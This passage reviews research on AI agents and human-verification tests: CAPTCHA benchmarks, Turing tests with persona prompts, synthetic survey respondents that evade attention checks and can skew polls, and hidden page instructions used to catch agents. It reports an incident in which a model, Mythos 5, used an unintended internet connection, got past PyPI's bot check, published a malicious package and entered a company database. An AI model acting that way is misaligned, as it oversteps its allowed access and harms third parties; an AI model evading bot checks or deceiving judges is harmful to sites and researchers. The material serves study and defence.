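| Planning several moves | Push two crates onto marks without blocking one of them | 93.3% | 76.0% | 70.7% |
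| Following change over time | Find the moment when two people make eye contact | 94.7% | 52.0% | 54.7% |

People found folding paper in the mind slightly harder than the other tasks, and GPT-6 Astra scored within seven percentage points of them. The gap was far wider on tasks that unfold over time, in which the player steps through up to 16 frames, one at a time, and has to follow or predict how people and objects move. If half of a site's visitors were copies of GPT-6 Astra, passing one of these tasks would raise the chance that a visitor was a person from 50% to about 65%. Passing a mental transformation task would raise it only to 52%.

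Some of the weakness on tasks about time may come from the models' instructions. Ding and colleagues gave each model the system prompt its developer recommends for operating a computer, and GPT-6 Astra's includes advice to bundle several actions into one turn where possible. In one failed attempt, a model sent nine frame steps in a single batch and skipped the frame it needed. Skipped frames and similar lapses account for 15 of GPT-6 Astra's 97 failures, compared with seven of Claude Opus 5.5's 130.

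The general public could score a good deal lower than the 94.1% human baseline on *TuringSpace*, which would shrink or erase people's lead over GPT-6 Astra. The baseline comes from three of the paper's own authors, who are used to thinking about this sort of puzzle and had no time limit. The task selection also favoured people, because two other authors had to find each task easy before it went into the set. Searles and colleagues found that people solved 50% to 85% of puzzles in use on real websites.

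#### More reasoning helps some models

Users can set how much reasoning most of these models write before acting. Ding and colleagues chose the medium setting for their main results, on the grounds that a person solves a CAPTCHA in about half a minute. They then ran four models at every setting on one version of the 125 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.6% at the lowest setting to 74.4% at the highest. GPT-6 Astra started at 67.2% and reached 83.2%, while GPT-6 Sol improved from 28.8% to 52.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash barely improved, scoring between 29.6% and 33.6% across all settings.

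So a cheaper model at full effort can match the best model at medium effort. People's lead over GPT-6 Astra falls from 20 percentage points to about 11 when the user pays for more reasoning. A pass rate therefore means little without the effort setting. A site that relied on Claude Sonnet 5.5's score of 37.1% at medium effort would badly underestimate the model.

Over ten models at medium effort, those that wrote more reasoning tended to have lower pass rates (the correlation was −0.75, with the amount of reasoning on a logarithmic scale). GPT-6 Astra used an average of 319 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per attempt, while Kimi K3, the best downloadable model, used 24,015 and solved 32.0%. The better models varied the length of their reasoning more. GPT-6 Astra wrote 2.3 times as much on the hardest quarter of the tasks as on the easiest, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini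 3.8 Flash wrote about the same amount on both.

Ding and colleagues examined the long reasoning in 293 failed attempts by Kimi K3 and two Qwen models, whose full reasoning is available. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled the attempts, and one of the researchers agreed with 92% of the labels in a sample of 50. In 68% of the failures, the decisive mistake appeared in the first two steps. The later reasoning included doubts about the mistake in 89% of the attempts, but the model abandoned it in only 7.5%. In 74%, the reasoning included at least one supporting detail that was not on the screen.

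In 36 attempts, a model worked out the right answer and then went back to its first one. In one case, the task was to tap the three toys behind a red cylinder, which had a purple ball resting on top of it. Qwen3.8-Max considered that the ball might be on top, and noted that this would leave exactly three toys behind. It then decided that toys in this kind of puzzle are never stacked, although nothing on the page suggested this, and tapped the ball.

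This helps explain why long deliberation can be so unproductive. But the analysis covers only failures by models well below the top, so it doesn't show that reasoning is useless on these tasks. The improvement in Claude Sonnet 5.5 suggests it can help.

#### Where the best models go wrong

Ding and colleagues also examined 380 failures by the three strongest models, and a human labeller attributed each to the earliest error that decided the outcome. In 217 of them, or 57%, the model had misread a screenshot. By far the most common mistake was misjudging depth, for example taking the cube nearest the camera for the largest. Another 135 came from faulty reasoning about a scene the model had read correctly, and the remaining 28 from failing to look at a frame that mattered.

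None of the failures came from clicking in the wrong place. In HLL, mid-range models often identified the right target but missed it when they clicked. The two benchmarks use different puzzles and models, so comparing them doesn't measure progress, but it does suggest that requiring an accurate click can no longer be relied on to stop the best agents.

The models still misread images on tasks where each action produced a new screenshot that could have revealed their mistakes. One model straightened a photograph, checked the result, judged it level and submitted it while it was still three degrees off. Of the 63 failures on manipulation tasks with feedback, 48 were perception errors. These errors also explain most of the difference between models. GPT-6 Astra failed 56 fewer puzzles than Gemini 4 Argon in this analysis, and misreadings account for 39 of that difference. All three models made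 nearly the same number of mistakes in predicting motion.

For puzzle designers, this means that much of people's current advantage lies in seeing depth in a flat picture. It is hard to say how long this will last. The differences between the three models suggest that developers are still improving this ability, and a puzzle that exploits the models' weakness could also help developers fix it.

The training experiment in the same paper suggests the same. Ding and colleagues trained a small, freely available model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 55,000 worked solutions from their puzzle programs. It scored 33.1%, slightly above Kimi K3, which is over 250 times larger. The comparison favours the small model, because it had been trained on the same 125 kinds of task, with other scenes and objects, while the tasks were new to Kimi K3. The small model was also unreliable, solving all three versions of a task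 only 12.8% of the time.

The training also improved the small model's performance on other kinds of puzzles. Its score rose from 56.4% to 73.6% on Chen and colleagues' seven conventional types, and from 26.9% to 36.9% on *Open CaptchaWorld*. The best agent of May 2025 had scored 40.0% on *Open CaptchaWorld*, though under somewhat different conditions, since Ding and colleagues left out one type of puzzle and made their model work from screenshots alone. Still, a small free model that had never practised on those puzzles now comes close to the best agent of eighteen months earlier. Practice on conventional CAPTCHAs, by contrast, had hardly helped other agents with the spatial ones.

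For all of these scores, Ding and colleagues added a sentence to each model's instructions giving it permission to solve the puzzles. If a model stopped to ask whether it could, a prepared reply told it to continue. Gemini 4 Argon still refused in a handful of attempts. The benchmark does not measure what a commercial model would do in ordinary use, without such permission.

### A finished game and a slow sign-up

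Two reports published within days of each other in September 2026 gave opposite impressions of how well agents handle CAPTCHAs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished a game made of CAPTCHAs in one report, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 spent hours trying to open a single account in the other. Schneier compared the two and concluded that it was hard to know what to believe.

The game, Neal Agarwal's *I'm Not a Robot*, has 48 levels. According to 爱范儿, it starts with something like an ordinary check and becomes steadily more absurd. The player has to find Wally in a wall of doodles, draw a perfect circle, repeat a sequence on a soundboard and park a car. Lausson (2026), in *« I'm Not a Robot »*, says the levels are designed to make people tear their hair out. According to 郑 (2026), in *Astra 非机器人验证 48 关全通，再见 reCAPTCHA！*, Sharif Shameem of OpenAI Labs demonstrated the result on 7 September.

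GPT-6 Astra finished the game, so it can pass every level, but this doesn't show how often it passes on the first try. If its chance on each level were 74.1%, its pass rate on the spatial puzzles, it would get through all 48 levels without a failure less than once in a million runs. Even people who passed each level 94.1% of the time would do so in only about 5% of runs. If the player can retry a failed level, though, the model would need only about 65 attempts in all. The game does seem to allow retries. One of Schneier's readers got stuck on a level that asks for vegetables, and another replied that he had found the right squares by trial and error.

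The calculation assumes that the model can pass every level at least some of the time, since retries would not help on a level it always failed. Among 48 very different tasks, some involving sound, timing or fine mouse control, Agarwal found none that GPT-6 Astra could not do.

Mythos 5 faced a real website, with real consequences, during a cybersecurity exercise that Anthropic describes in its report on the incident. The model had to extract secret information from a fictional company's computer. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model decided to plant a malicious package on PyPI, the public index that most Python software comes from. To do that, it needed an account.

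According to Anthropic's timeline, the model had settled on the plan by about its 70th action, and the package appeared at around the 1,400th. Anthropic writes that the model spent most of the session trying to upload it, and mentions attempts to register email addresses and a search for a phone number. The model tried and failed to find money to buy a number. The CAPTCHA was one obstacle among several, though press accounts based on the full transcript present it as the main one. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) puts the transcript at 1,022 pages, and *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the model devoted hundreds of those pages to the bot protection.

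The transcript shows the model failing in several ways. Сизов recounts that it read a set of distorted letters without trouble, but the sign-up form rejected it because another check on the page was incomplete. In the account Schneier quotes, it did not notice that a puzzle had opened in a new window. InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026) describes the model going back and forth between nearly identical crocodiles and frogs in search of the odd one out. Later it began to get such puzzles right, but it deliberated for more than two minutes, so the check expired and the site kept refusing its answers.

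Neither HLL nor *TuringSpace* would have recorded that last failure. HLL allowed 20 minutes per puzzle, and *TuringSpace* limited steps but not time. In both, a right answer after three minutes counts as a pass, but on the sign-up page it did not count. The higher scores that Ding and colleagues obtained with more reasoning may therefore be partly out of reach on a site with a short deadline, depending on how quickly the model writes. A short deadline also shuts out people who need longer.

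Given these differences, the two reports do not conflict. They concern different models and different puzzles. The benchmarks show wide gaps even between models of the same generation, and in HLL one model could score 98% on one type of puzzle and 25% on another. The game also rewards persistence, while the sign-up page had a deadline and required several checks to succeed in the same session.

Mythos 5 also eventually got past PyPI's bot protection and registered an account. It published three versions of its package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database. Before registering, the model had remarked that the check on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet", but it convinced itself otherwise one action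 later.

A test that requires hundreds of pages of reasoning for each account would be an excellent defence against spam, because a spammer needs thousands of accounts and earns almost nothing from each. On PyPI, a single account was enough to do damage. The CAPTCHA delayed the model but did not keep it out, and the harm ended only when PyPI removed the package, within an hour after it appeared.

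## Experiments with human judges: conversation as a test

A CAPTCHA becomes less effective over time partly because the program that generates and marks it can also supply training data for a solver. In a Turing test, a human judge holds a conversation, and no such program generates the questions. The test relies on the judge's freedom to invent questions on the spot, follow up an odd answer, and consider the tone of a reply as well as its content.

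### The three-party design and its results

In the simplest version of the test, the judge chats with one partner and says whether it is a person or a machine. The verdicts are hard to interpret, because a trusting judge who calls everyone human will pass every machine. In the three-party version, which is closer to Turing's original, the judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time and has to pick the person. If judges pick the machine half the time, they are doing no better than chance.

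Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, were the first to report that a model had passed this version. Their fuller account, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a replication with longer games. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the person the judge had to identify. Judges saw the two chats side by side and had five minutes. The software delayed the machine's replies to imitate reading and typing. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

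The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The three language models received the rules of the game, some recent news, and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona prompt, which describes a character for the model to play. The character was a shy, slightly nerdy 19-year-old who writes short messages with some slang, knows little about the world and doesn't try very hard to seem human. The table shows how often judges picked each machine as the person.

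| Machine | Students | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 72.8% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56.3% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% | 42.1% | 35.5% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21.6% |

Judges found the real person in more than three-quarters of the games with ELIZA, so they were not simply guessing. When GPT-4.5 used the persona, they were right only 27% of the time. Even without the persona, they were right in only about 64% of games, which is within the 70% limit that Turing predicted.

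Judges took GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human 73% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. A judge who reversed every one of these verdicts would have been right 73% of the time, so the chats contained evidence that judges misread. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines write, and a model can match their idea of a person better than a real person does. They add that the human players might have done as well if they had also been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

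### What judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about things like the other player's day or job. In half of games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included the kind of questions about knowledge and reasoning that Turing had imagined.

Judges were right most often when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a familiar trick for making a model abandon its instructions. The popular questions were less useful, and questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate answers to such questions because they were trained on a great deal of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. They also warn that the judges who sent strange messages may have been more skilful anyway.

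Judges most often cited writing style, such as a typo, to explain their verdicts. They were most likely to be right when they cited how directly a player handled questions or gaps in a player's knowledge. One judge picked a player who didn't know something "that any AI should know".

Judges who rely on style can do worse than if they guessed. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. The model passed, although they had expected it to fail because Finnish is much rarer than English in training data and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the formal language. In 23 rounds, judges explicitly treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. They were right in two of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. In earlier experiments, in which people pretended to belong to a group, language had been the most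 reliable clue. Judges may have applied a rule that works on human impostors to a machine that writes slang fluently.

### Why the students did better

Across all six machines, the students picked the real person in 61% of games and the Prolific workers did so in 47%. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could use shared knowledge, for instance by asking about the latest slang or where to eat lunch on campus.

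This is a conjecture, and their data give it limited support. If campus knowledge were the main reason, the students' advantage should appear mostly in questions that draw on it. But the students did better with all but one type of question, and they also asked more questions about logic and mathematics. The model's instructions included the current psychology class schedule, which would have helped it with some local questions.

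Age may also have played a part. The students averaged 21 years old and the Prolific workers 39, so the real students probably wrote more like the 19-year-old persona, which would have reduced the model's advantage. But age cannot explain why students were also better at spotting ELIZA. Students still chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over a fellow student 69% of the time.

Common ground may help judges more when it is narrower. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model handled slang and facts well but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Asking about experience worked badly for Jones and Bergen's judges, who were mostly chatting to strangers about everyday life, but a climber who has been frightened on a rock face has a more specific experience to compare the answer with.

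### Longer games, persona prompts and better judges

Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific workers and a limit of 15 minutes instead of five. Judges could not stop early, and the median conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead, with the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 as the person in 89 of 150 games (59.3%), LLaMa in 55.6% and ELIZA in 16.8%.

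GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 are different models, so GPT-5's lower score does not show that extra time helps judges. LLaMa is a fairer comparison. Its score among Prolific workers fell from 64.7% in the short games to 55.6% in the long ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In the short games, judges also did somewhat better against LLaMa when the conversation lasted longer. Extra time may therefore help a little, but judges still could not reliably identify the person when given three times as long.

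The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. At the end, 17 of 36 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Despite the length of the games, little was said, and judges asked an average of only about five questions. With so few judges, the experiment could have missed a moderate ability to spot the model. The researchers also gave the model the length of the person's answer so that it could match it, which removed one possible clue. Nobody in these experiments talked to a model for days or weeks, as the victim of a romance scam might.

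Another objection is that the person who wrote the persona prompt deserves part of the credit. Without the prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did no better than chance among Prolific workers and clearly failed among students. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen still acknowledges a limitation, saying that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes.

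The Finnish test weakens this point for newer models. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to write the prompt. It proposed the persona of a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes casually, sometimes hesitates and forgets details, and avoids sounding too balanced or helpful. The researchers used this prompt in every game, adding only the instruction about length. For someone defending a website, it hardly matters whether a person or the model wrote the prompt, because an attacker needs to write or obtain a good one only once and can then use it in any number of conversations.

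The third common objection is that fooling many ordinary people does not mean a model could fool a trained judge. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, makes this argument in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted how well people judged. But using chatbots often is not the same as practising telling them from people, and the participants got no feedback between games. Jones and Bergen list experts, practice with feedback and rewards for correct verdicts as things to study next.

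The closest thing to a test with technical judges is a small study by Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, which put people and models together in three-minute group chats of four. Of the 17 people, 13 had a background in computing. The researchers report that people were 72% accurate, but the models were small ones that anyone can download, and they were easy to spot because they wrote far more and longer messages than the people did. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the same judges would do against a leading model with a good persona.

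Speech has so far been harder for machines to imitate than text, though the evidence dates from September 2025 or earlier. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,968 judgments from 397 people, who listened to recorded conversations and said whether one of the speakers was human. The listeners could not ask questions of their own. They judged the nine speech systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system, and real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems kept track of the conversation nearly as well as people did, but their rhythm, stress and emotion sounded wrong. Listeners who knew AI best were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who knew it least, so experience may help more with voices than with text.

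### What the transcripts still give away

Software might identify the real person more accurately than human judges do. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether various programs could find the chat with the real person in each of 557 pairs from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The original human judges had been right in 54.6% of these games. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.9%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of text from language models, was right in 89.4%.

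When models were given the persona prompt, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy against them fell from 95.8% to 59.0%, and human judges' accuracy fell from 68.5% to 39.9%. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. The persona apparently changed the cues that people and language models rely on without removing the statistical traces in the wording. GPTZero was right about ELIZA only 59% of the time because ELIZA does not write like a language model, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 recognised ELIZA's clumsy replies every time.

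These figures somewhat overstate how well the software would do in practice. A forum moderator or a job interviewer usually has one conversation to assess, rather than a pair in which one speaker is known to be human and the other a machine. When GPTZero classified each chat separately, its accuracy was 77.4%. The judging programs were also newer than the models they judged, and Hager and colleagues note that the programs may have seen those models' output in training.

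Human judges are also expensive. Jones and Bergen paid Prolific workers about $16.50 an hour, so five minutes of judging would cost a site about $1.40 per visitor. That is hundreds of times what a solver service charges for a CAPTCHA, and the judge's verdict can still be no better than a guess when the AI has been given a persona prompt.

### Imitating a particular person

All these judges were trying to tell whether they were talking to a person, no matter who. Someone who receives a message from a friend needs to know whether it really comes from that friend, and can use years of acquaintance to judge.

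In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) designed the Personal Imitation Game to study this. The judge chats for up to ten minutes with two players, a particular friend and someone pretending to be that friend. They discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The researchers first had ten groups of three friends play without any machine. Judges won money for being right, but they identified the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds (56.7%), which is not distinguishable from guessing.

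The researchers then built an imitation of the lead author with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model. It could search 434,085 messages from about ten years of his chats, and its instructions included an autobiography, a personality profile and notes on his writing style. Twenty of his friends played against it without knowing a machine was involved. In one set of games, the model and a human friend both claimed to be the author, and judges chose the model in seven of ten games. In another set, the judge chatted with the real author and the model, and picked the real author in 13 of 20 games.

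Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the experiment does not show that the model imitates the author better than his friends do, or that his friends can tell it from him. The author was handling two chats at once in the second set, which may have made him seem less like himself. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, six of the 20 friends said they had suspected it. Several players noticed that the model overdid his habits, such as by using too many emojis.

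Two other experiments suggest that knowing the person does help. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also used about ten years of one volunteer's messages, and asked people to rank the volunteer's real replies against imitations. Five strangers preferred some of the imitations, but seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years put the real reply first most often. The model was small, and the judges read only single replies. In *IMPersona* (2025), the best imitation passed 44% of the time with judges who knew the person. It combined extra training on the person's messages with a memory. The best imitation that used only a prompt passed 25% of the time.

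None of this settles whether shared private knowledge would work as a test. The Personal Imitation Game banned obvious questions, such as what the judge had given the friend for a birthday, because the researchers thought they would make the game trivial, so private knowledge came up only by accident. One judge recognised the author when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The model saw the same exchange but did not follow up on it. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, the model seldom invented facts but also rarely used real ones, even when they were in the archive.

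A newer model might search the archive better. A question about a birthday present tests whether the other party has one fact, and a machine with ten years of messages may well have it, just as a thief with a customer's credit file can pass a bank's identity quiz. A friend who wants to be sure would do better to ask about something the two friends never wrote down.

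## Experiments with quizzes, reasoning items and attention checks

A friend's question about something never written down is hard for a machine because no text contains the answer. Screening questions in words are usually easier, because almost everyone has to be able to answer them, and whatever almost everyone knows appears many times in the text that language models learn from. A forum might ask newcomers the colour of a ripe lemon, for example. The answer to a sum or short reasoning question may not appear anywhere, but it follows from the question by steps that the same text demonstrates repeatedly. Questions in words stopped keeping machines out before most picture puzzles did, because a model can answer them without interpreting a picture or aiming a click.

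### Registration and identity quizzes

*MCA-Bench* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared people with a small, freely available model on 20 types of puzzle, after training the model on each type. On the two plain-text types, the model answered 98.5% of the sums and 97.0% of the commonsense questions correctly, compared with 97.0% and 86.0% for people. The model found two misplaced tiles in a picture 1.5% of the time, while people found them 80.5% of the time. If half of a site's visitors were copies of this model, a right answer to a commonsense question would lower the chance that the visitor who gave it was a person from 50% to 47%.

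The training hardly mattered for the text questions. Given two tries, the untrained model solved 96.0% of the sums and 92.0% of the commonsense questions. A model from the same family had written the questions, which may have helped, but OpenAI's GPT-4o did about as well. Registration quizzes use the same kinds of question, but Wu and colleagues had these made for the benchmark, so the results do not show how often software passes the quiz on any real forum.

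Rewording the questions would help keep models out if they had only memorised the answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that the questions in MMLU, a standard exam for testing models, are widely available online, but cautions that this does not prove that a model has memorised them. Whether models have memorised answers matters little for a registration quiz that asks for sums, because they can also solve new ones.

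In *Creating a Bot-tleneck for malicious AI*, the psychologists Rodriguez and Oppenheimer (2024) tried to write better questions. They asked 906 online workers questions such as which of these is generally the loudest: a car horn, chilli oil, socks or buffalo sauce. They also asked the workers to write about odd pictures, such as one of a pair of feet carved from ice, and had three assistants judge whether each reply looked human. Workers whose replies all looked human got 99.7% of questions like the one about loudness right. Those whose replies all looked like a bot's got 48.8%, compared with 25% for guessing, but this group may have included careless people as well as simple programs. Rodriguez and Oppenheimer already suspected that ChatGPT could answer such questions, and thought all their question types would probably fail eventually.

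The results on sums and commonsense questions do not apply to identity quizzes, such as a bank asking a customer for the name of a street where she used to live. A better model is no more likely to answer these correctly unless it has the customer's records.

### A synthetic respondent

A survey company usually has no record of a respondent's opinions to check answers against, so it relies on attention checks and on whether the answers are consistent with each other. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested both with a synthetic respondent, a program that takes surveys by itself. The program ran on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each survey, it received an invented person's age, gender, race, education, income, party and state, and it kept a record of its earlier answers. Its instructions were about 500 words long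 and contained no guidance on how to answer particular questions.

Westwood took 20 attention checks from four academic papers. Some were instructions to choose a certain option, while others were reading comprehension tests, small logic problems or requests for a promise to pay attention. He ran each check 300 times, with a new invented person each time, for 6,000 trials in total. The program made ten mistakes, a pass rate of 99.8%, and answered 18 of the 20 checks perfectly. It also never claimed to have done something impossible, such as visiting the moon, or to live in a town that doesn't exist. When the instructions were for people to type one number and language models another, the program always typed the number meant for people.

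The 99.8% pass rate applies only to the 6,000 attention-check trials. The abstract of the published article, reproduced in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), gives the same figure. Press accounts applied the rate to a different total. Euronews (2025) reported that in over 43,000 tests the tool fooled 99.8% of "systems" into thinking it was human. Westwood's whole analysis covers 43,800 answers to 139 questions, but many of the questions, such as those about rent or children, have no right answer. The experiment also did not measure how many survey systems the program could get into. To save time, Westwood had the model generate its answers without the part of the program that fills in web pages. He demonstrated the full process separately, and reports that it could enter answers on pages that displayed a reCAPTCHA badge.

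The 6,000 trials also repeat only 20 questions, so they are strong evidence about those questions but weaker evidence about attention checks in general. Westwood didn't give the same survey to a group of people, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have passed more often than the program. If careful people pass less than 99.8% of the time, which seems likely, passing is slight evidence that the respondent is a machine.

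The invented people also gave consistent answers. Average reported monthly rent rose from $591 in the lowest income bracket to $2,154 in the highest. Respondents over 65 said they had children but spent no time at children's sports, and in one case the model's explanation was that the children had grown up. A bank that holds the real record could detect false answers even if they were consistent, but a survey company has only the answers to check.

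#### How few answers would change a poll

Careless respondents mostly add noise to a survey, but synthetic respondents can push the result in a chosen direction. Westwood instructed the AI to favour one party while still truthfully reporting the party of the invented person it was answering as. In a question about the 2028 election, support for the Republican candidate rose from 38.3% to 97.3% with the pro-Republican instruction and fell to 1% with the pro-Democratic one. The mix of party members in the sample hardly changed, so checking it would not have revealed the manipulation.

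The program could also distort an experiment without any such instruction. In one experiment, respondents say whether they would support a military strike on a country, which is described as a democracy in some versions and not in others. The model correctly identified the researchers' hypothesis, that people are more willing to attack non-democracies, in over 84% of trials. The difference between its answers for democracies and non-democracies was 22 percentage points larger than in the original study of people.

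Westwood then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated that 10 to 52 fake answers, depending on the poll, would have changed which candidate was ahead. For example, in a poll of 1,600 people with a one-point lead, the leader has 16 more supporters than the rival, so 17 extra answers for the rival reverse the order. Moving the new result outside the poll's margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 fake answers.

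These numbers are small because the race was close, and they assume that the fake respondents are already in the sample. An attacker would first have to open accounts with the survey company and then be selected for the poll. Westwood thinks surveys that anyone can join are the most exposed, and those that recruit people by random phone call or postal address are probably immune.

He estimates that completing a typical survey costs about five cents, compared with a payment of $1.50, so ordinary fraud could also be profitable. His experiment does not measure how many automated answers reach real surveys.

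### Questions that a person should fail

Models can answer almost any question likely to appear in a survey, so some researchers have tried to use this ability to detect them. A shibboleth is a word that outsiders reveal themselves by mispronouncing. A reverse shibboleth is a question that a model answers easily and most people cannot, so a right answer is suspicious. *Bot or Human?* (2023) proposed asking for the capitals of all the US states. GPT-3.5 listed them, while the person in the example replied "I don't know."

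The test detects a machine only if the machine attempts the task. Most honest people will say they don't know the answer, so the survey company cannot reject anyone for saying so, and a model that claims not to know passes. Westwood's program received six such tasks, including reciting the US Constitution, writing code in the old programming language FORTRAN and solving a calculus problem. It declined 97.7% of the time. It attempted the calculus problem most often, in about 12% of trials. Its few attempts across all the tasks came mostly when it was playing someone with a postgraduate degree.

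The 97.7% figure is less general than the one for attention checks, because Westwood had refined the program's instructions on questions designed to detect superhuman answers, then left them unchanged for the other experiments. It shows that a model can be instructed to avoid superhuman answers to questions its designer expects, but not how it would respond to unfamiliar ones.

Pretending to know only some things is harder. When asked for all the state capitals, the program got 74.8% right overall, which Westwood concedes is unrealistically high for a typical person. Its score ranged from 30.0% when it posed as people without a high-school diploma to 95.5% when it posed as postgraduates. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) found a similar difficulty. Without instructions to imitate people, models had near-perfect memory in all ten tasks. Asking them to imitate people made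 their performance consistently and substantially more humanlike across many models on only one task, recalling a story freely. A program that limited what the model could hold in memory came closer to human performance, so developers could build in realistic forgetting.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, compared AI agents with people, which Westwood's experiment did not do. They put 12 tests into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person, and to three commercial agents and several agents built for the purpose. Five of the tests each caught more than 40% of the commercial agents while wrongly flagging fewer than 2% of people. One of the five, a reverse shibboleth in several parts, caught agents even though they had been instructed not to reveal superhuman abilities. Having several parts may help because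 the agent has to judge repeatedly what an ordinary person would know.

The five effective tests included no attention checks, questions about impossible events or questions about AI use, which supports Westwood's main result. On some of the other tests, more than 16% of the people failed. Without the in-person group, the researchers might have mistaken those people for machines. Westwood warns of the same problem with ever harder questions, which tend to exclude people with less education and those answering in a second language.

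### Hidden labels and hidden instructions

Web pages contain text that visitors never see, such as descriptions of pictures, and many agents read this text directly. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) built a survey with one page of written questions and one of picture questions, each including an attention check. They tested three small, freely available models on it in 600 runs. The models passed both attention checks in every completed run. They could not process images, but they picked the right picture by reading its label.

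When Panda and colleagues replaced the pictures' labels and file names with meaningless ones, the models still finished the survey, but their accuracy on the pictures fell towards the 50% expected from guessing. They also tried three models that could process screenshots. Two never finished, but the third still passed the picture attention check at a high rate, and its accuracy on the other pictures fell much less. Removing meaningful labels therefore mainly stops models that cannot process images, but it also stops blind respondents, whose screen readers rely on those labels.

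AI agents tend to read a page's code, so researchers can exploit this by adding instructions there that people won't see. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues placed six such instructions in a survey about attitudes to AI (*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, 2026). Three directed the agent to add something irrelevant to an answer, and three directed it to reveal its own instructions. The survey also included an invisible box that only software could tick. Nine agents, told to ignore embedded commands, each took the survey 40 times in early 2026.

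The only hidden instruction that worked reliably told agents to mention mango ice cream in their closing comments. It caught five of the nine agents in every run. The other two instructions to add something caught an agent in only one run in total, and the three that asked agents to reveal their instructions caught none. The table shows how often the mango instruction and the invisible box caught each agent, and what each survey cost to complete.

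| Agent | How it takes in the page | Mango instruction | Invisible box | Cost per survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 | Code only | 100% | 60% | Electricity |
| Ministral 3 | Code only | 100% | 50% | Electricity |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Code only | 100% | 70% | Electricity |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Code only | 100% | 95% | $0.04 |
| GPT-4o | Code only | 100% | 80% | $0.60 |
| Browser Use | Code and screenshots | 0% | 100% | $0.05 |
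| Perplexity Comet | Code and screenshots | 0% | 15% | $0.50 |
| GPT Agent | Code and screenshots | 0% | 3% | $0.50 |
| Manus 1.6 Lite | Code and screenshots | 0% | 58% | $1.81 |

The mango instruction worked on all the agents that received no screenshots and on none of those that did. An agent with screenshots could notice that an instruction is out of place by comparing the code with the visible page. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Browser Use received screenshots and still ticked the invisible box every time. The experiment also cannot show why this instruction worked when the other two of its kind failed, because it differed from them in its wording, in the question it accompanied and in how the page concealed it.

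Zhang and colleagues had more success with hidden instructions. Both of the ones they tried were among the five effective tests, even though two of their three commercial agents were Comet and Manus, which none of Rilla and colleagues' hidden instructions caught. The difference may be due to what the agents were told beforehand. Rilla and colleagues explicitly told theirs to disregard embedded commands, while Zhang and colleagues' basic guidance covered admitting to being an AI, impossible events and superhuman abilities. If so, hidden instructions catch people who haven't thought about them, and will catch fewer as the trick becomes better known.

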